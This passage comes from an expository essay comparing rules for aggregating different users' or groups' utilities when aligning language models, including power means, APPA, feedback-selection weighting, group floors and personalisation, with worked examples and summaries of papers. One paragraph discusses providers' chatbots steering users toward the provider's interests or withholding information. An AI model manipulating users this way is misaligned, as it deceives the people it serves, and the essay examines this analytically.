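Problems also arise even when people answer honestly. A developer has far fewer choices from each person than from each group, so individuals rank last by chance even more often than small groups do. If everyone's true utility is 5 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the lowest tenth of the estimates will average about 3.2.

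There is also no obvious way to choose the fraction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose fraction a developer can change after training, although the method guards against the worst responses instead of protecting the worst-off people. The paper doesn't recommend a particular fraction, but suggests setting it by regulation or by trying several values and comparing the results.

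The calculation can also be used with group labels. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies it across groups, as a more lenient test than one of only the worst group. With 1,920 intersections, a developer could average the worst 5% (96 groups) so that no single noisy estimate decides the result. *Quantile Risk Control* instead applies it within each group, in a test on nursery school applicants grouped by family finances. This protects badly served members whom a group average would hide, such as the engineer among the older chatbot users.

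### Extra but finite weight

With a cut-off at 10%, a person just inside the worst-off tenth counts fully and a person just outside doesn't count at all. A concave welfare function avoids this sharp edge by giving everyone some weight, and more to people who are worse off. A common choice is the power mean,

$$M_p(\pi)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i}u_i(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1,$$

which becomes the geometric mean at $p=0$. The exponent $p$ sets how strongly the rule favours the worse-off.

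| Exponent $p$ | A and B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (average) | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 5.20 | 4 | 3.16 |
| −1 | 4.50 | 4 | 1.82 |
| −2 | 4.02 | 4 | 1.41 |
| −5 | 3.44 | 4 | 1.15 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A and B win until $p$ falls to about −2.07, and C wins below that. A lower exponent gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. A small gain to somebody at 3 counts $3^{1-p}$ times as much as the same gain to somebody at 9, so the two gains count equally at $p=1$, but the first counts 9 times as much at $p=-1$ and 729 times as much at $p=-5$.

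Because these ratios are finite, the rule can avoid the worst results of both the average rule and maximin. In the earlier example, 1% of users get 3 and the rest get 9. Suppose one new policy gives the two groups 3.1 and 3.2, and another gives them 6 and 8.9. At $p=-1$ the current policy scores 8.82, the first new policy 3.20 and the second 8.86. Like Voorhoeve's principle, the rule allows a slight loss to the majority for a large gain to the minority, but not a large loss for a tiny gain.

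The power mean requires more of the utility scale than maximin does. It works only with positive numbers, and its ranking can depend on where zero is set, even if everyone has the same zero. If we add 10 to every utility in the table, A and B beat C at $p=-5$ by 14.5 to 14, whereas C won before. The addition does not change which option group maximin selects. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so search-engine evaluators who use that mean replace zeros with a small positive number, as Diaz describes, and the size of that number affects the scores.

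Applying the formula to group averages instead of individuals makes the result depend on the list again, though less strongly. At $p=-1$, the choice is A for age groups, B for regions, D for the four overlapping groups, and a tie between A and B for the four combinations. At $p=0$, D no longer wins for the overlapping groups. At $p=1$, all four lists give the same tie because the groups within each list are equal in size.

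### Training with an exponent

Training a language model on a power mean is harder than training it on a weighted average. A developer who already has one model for each group can get the best policy for any weighted average by combining the models' probabilities, without further training, but this shortcut fails when $p$ is below 1. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, turn the hard problem into a series of easy ones. They choose a target score $c$ and consider the set of all combinations of rewards whose power mean is at least $c$. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

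1. Work out the average rewards under the current policy.
2. Find the nearest point in the target set.
3. Use the direction from the current rewards to that point as a set of weights.
4. Find the best policy for the rewards weighted in this way.

When $p=-\infty$, the target set contains the combinations in which every reward is at least $c$. If two groups have rewards of 2 and 3 and $c=4$, the nearest point in the set is (4, 4). The first group is 2 short and the second is 1 short, so their weights are two-thirds and one-third. MaxMin-RLHF would put all the weight on the first group at this step.

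Xiong and Singh prove that this version recovers maximin if $c$ is close to the highest minimum that any policy can reach. If $c$ is off by $\delta$ and there are $m$ rewards, the minimum is at most $(\sqrt m+1)\,\delta$ below the best possible one. For example, with four rewards and $\delta = 0.1$, it is at most 0.3 below.

Their experiments balanced objectives such as harmlessness and humour, not the interests of demographic groups. They describe their results as better than MaxMin-RLHF's, but judged by the lower of the two rewards, each method did better in one comparison. For harmlessness and humour, the lower reward was 1.146 with MaxMin-RLHF and 1.097 with the new method. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was −0.135 with MaxMin-RLHF and 0.034 with the new method. The new method's clearer advantage is that a developer can try several exponents without retraining a model for each.

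*APPA* starts from a different formula, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024:

$$\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{g}e^{\alpha r_g}\Big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups and $r_g$ is group $g$'s reward. The result is the average at $\alpha=0$ and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards $-\infty$. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy scores highest, so the choice of policy doesn't depend on where zero is set, as it can with the power mean.

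APPA gives each group its own weight and updates it during training, instead of fixing one exponent in advance. It keeps a running score $h_g$ for each group, which is 80% the old score and 20% the latest reward, and sets the group's weight in proportion to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. Two groups with running scores of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 27% and 73%, while scores of 0.80 and 0.79 give close to equal weights. Once the groups' rewards typically differ by less than about 10% of their mean, the algorithm uses a plain average.

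These weights are positive, and with positive exponents Park's formula no longer scores an answer higher for having even rewards across groups. APPA prioritises badly served groups only through the running scores, so in practice it behaves much like a weighted average with changing weights.

The table shows results for three ways of combining the groups' rewards. Each cell gives the average score across groups, followed by the lowest group score. In the first task, the model predicted the distribution of a group's answers to a survey question. In the second, it ranked the answers by popularity.

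| Groups, task and model | Plain average | Minimum | *APPA* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries, shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
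| US groups, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

APPA's 28% improvement for the worst group over plain averaging comes from the fourth row. APPA does best on both measures in all the country tests. The US results are more mixed. When the small Qwen model predicted shares for US groups, training on the minimum gave a higher average (0.823) than APPA (0.780).

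In the first two rows, training on the minimum produced a slightly lower minimum than training on the average did. By definition, no policy has a higher minimum than the true maximin policy, so training on the minimum must have failed to find that policy. These tests are evidence that shifting weights make a better training signal than the minimum alone, but they don't count against maximin as a goal. A developer who wants the highest minimum might reach it more easily with APPA.

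### Whose feedback to collect

A developer can also apply a concave function to individuals earlier, when deciding whom to ask. Human feedback is expensive, so developers often use a language model to predict what a person would choose. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, which allocates a limited number of human labels to the people and questions where those labels matter most.

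Here a person's utility $U_i$ is how accurately the training data represents their choices: 1 minus the average squared error of the guesses, where a human label counts as having no error. For a set $S$ of comparisons to label, the method maximises

$$J(S)=\sum_i w_i\,h_\rho\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big),\qquad h_\rho(u)=\frac{u^\rho}{\rho},$$

with a logarithm in place of $h_\rho$ when $\rho=0$. The exponent $\rho$ works like $p$ in the power mean, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The weights $w_i$ are equal, except that members of a group the developer designates count $\gamma$ times as much as everybody else.

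The exponent $\rho$ protects anyone whom the data represents badly, whether or not they have a group label, while $\gamma$ favours a designated group however well the data represents it. The two can conflict, as the values in the main experiments show ($\rho=-5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\gamma=2$). With these values, an improvement for somebody at 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for somebody at 0.85. But if only the second person is in the designated group, their improvement counts double and takes priority.

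The method has to estimate the errors before anyone supplies a label, so it compares the base model's prediction with the average prediction of three other models. If the base model gives a 20% chance that a person prefers a response and the others average 90%, the expected squared error is 0.58, and the comparison is worth labelling. If both figures are 90%, the expected squared error is 0.09. The algorithm repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain in $J$, and Ding and colleagues prove that this selection is the best possible for the estimated objective.

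A person whom all the models misunderstand will be overlooked, because the models agree. If the true chance in the last example is 10%, the real expected error is 0.73, eight times the estimate. Small groups with little text online seem especially likely to be misunderstood in this way.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on four collections of 67 to 77 invented user profiles, with more than 600 comparisons per profile. A language model made the choices that served as "human" labels for each profile. When 20% of the comparisons had these labels, the trained model closed 75 to 86% of the average gap in predictive accuracy between a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels. The best rival method closed 50 to 59%.

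The whole gap behind these percentages was probably no more than about three percentage points of utility, since the new method led that rival by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The welfare settings mattered even less. When the researchers varied $\gamma$ and $\rho$ in two collections and retrained the model, no measure of its accuracy for the profiles in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points. Choosing informative comparisons clearly helped, but the results give little reason to expect that prioritizing badly represented people more strongly will noticeably change the finished model.

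Accurate data about a person also doesn't guarantee them a good outcome. A developer could represent everybody's choices perfectly and still train a model that follows the majority.

### A floor for each group

Developers who want to keep groups but limit their influence can set a minimum acceptable level $f_g$ for each one and maximise the average above it:

$$\max_\pi\ \bar U(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_g(\pi)\ge f_g\ \text{ for every group } g.$$

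This rule resembles the mixed principle that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants supported for incomes. If the floor is the highest minimum that any policy can reach, the rule becomes the repaired version of maximin that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe. A lower floor leaves more room to raise the average.

The choice of groups matters only when the floor rules out a policy. The table applies the same floor to every group in the four-policy example.

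| Groups on the list | Floor of 3 | Floor of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young, old | A and B tie | A |
| North, south | A and B tie | B |
| Young, old, north, south | A and B tie | D |
| The four combinations | A and B tie | C |

All four lists give the same answer with a floor of 3, but with a floor of 4 each list gives the answer it gives under group maximin, so the choice of categories matters just as much as it does there.

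Ding and colleagues prove a related result for choosing labels. Suppose the groups form a partition and at least one selection meets every floor. Then there is a set of group weights for which a selection that meets every floor has the highest weighted average. As with maximin, the right weights depend on the options available, and other selections may tie with that one. Giving extra weight to a single designated group is not always enough.

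Like maximin, a floor can be troublingly absolute. If the 1% of users at 3 need 3.05 to reach their floor, and the only alternative policy gives them 3.1 and everybody else 3.2, the rule requires that policy. Floors are easier to defend when the number has its own meaning, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers about medicines, than when it is a point on a satisfaction scale. If a small group's true average is 4.2 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the estimate will fall below a floor of 4 by chance about a third of the time.

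Sometimes no policy meets every floor, as with a floor of 5 for the four combinations. Xiong and Singh's method then searches for the policy that comes closest. They tested it with two artificial groups that set different requirements for the same objectives. It came closer than a version of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten comparisons.

### Different behaviour for different people

So far, every rule for choosing a policy has assumed that everybody gets the same one. If the model can tell users apart, it can give young southerners what B gives them, old northerners what A gives them, and the other two kinds of user what D gives them. The utilities are then 10, 9, 9 and 10, so the worst-off person gets 9. That is more than the overall average under A, B, C or D, so personalisation scores highest under group maximin whether users are grouped by age, by region or in any other way.

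Collina and colleagues examine when a market would produce this result even if no company shared its users' goals. In their model, each AI provider commits to a way of conversing, and users choose among the providers. A drug manufacturer's chatbot, for example, might steer doctors towards its own products. They prove that every user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all providers share, if providers can treat each user differently and some positive combination of the providers' interests approximates each user's interests. If each provider must treat all users alike, there can be outcomes in which no provider reveals anything useful, even when the condition on interests holds. A provider may withhold information from everyone to prevent a result it dislikes for some users.

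This theorem assumes that users choose perfectly and that each user's utility depends only on their own action. But many conflicts involve people other than the user. A landlord may be delighted with a model that drafts intimidating letters to a tenant, and an abusive man may want help finding his former partner. Personalising the model further to these users' wishes would increase the harm to others, and that harm would not appear in any average over users.

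Some decisions also still have to be shared. A company needs one policy on whether its model will write political advertising, and a forum that uses a model as its moderator needs one set of rules for everyone. Setting different rules by religion or party would give people different rights on the same forum.

Personalisation can also move the competition from answers to resources. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, the model received each user's profile, so one person's favourite answer did not displace another's. People still competed for labels, however, much as the five countries in the work by Ramesh and colleagues competed for a small model's training effort. A developer who personalises may still need one of the other rules to decide whose needs the model learns well.

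### What each rule needs

All of these rules assume that utilities can be compared between people or groups, except that personalisation does not need such comparisons when nobody's answer affects anybody else. The last column shows each rule's choice in the four-policy example.

| Rule | Group labels | Individual utilities | Threshold or exponent | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group maximin | Yes | No, group averages are enough | None | A, B, C or D, depending on the list |
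| Worst-off fraction | No | Yes | The fraction | C below 60%, A and B tie above |
| Power mean over individuals | No | Yes, with a meaningful zero | The exponent | A and B tie down to about −2.07, C below |
| Power mean over groups | Yes | No | The exponent | At −1: A, B, D, or A and B tied, depending on the list |
| *APPA* | Yes | No | How sharply weights respond, and when to return to the average | Depends on the list and the training run |
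| Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition | Only for a designated group | Yes, as the accuracy of each person's data | The exponent and the group's extra weight | None, since it selects feedback |
| Group floors | Yes | No | A floor for each group | Floor of 3: A and B tie. Floor of 4: as group maximin |
| Personalisation | No | Each user's own preferences | None | Each kind of user gets their best option |
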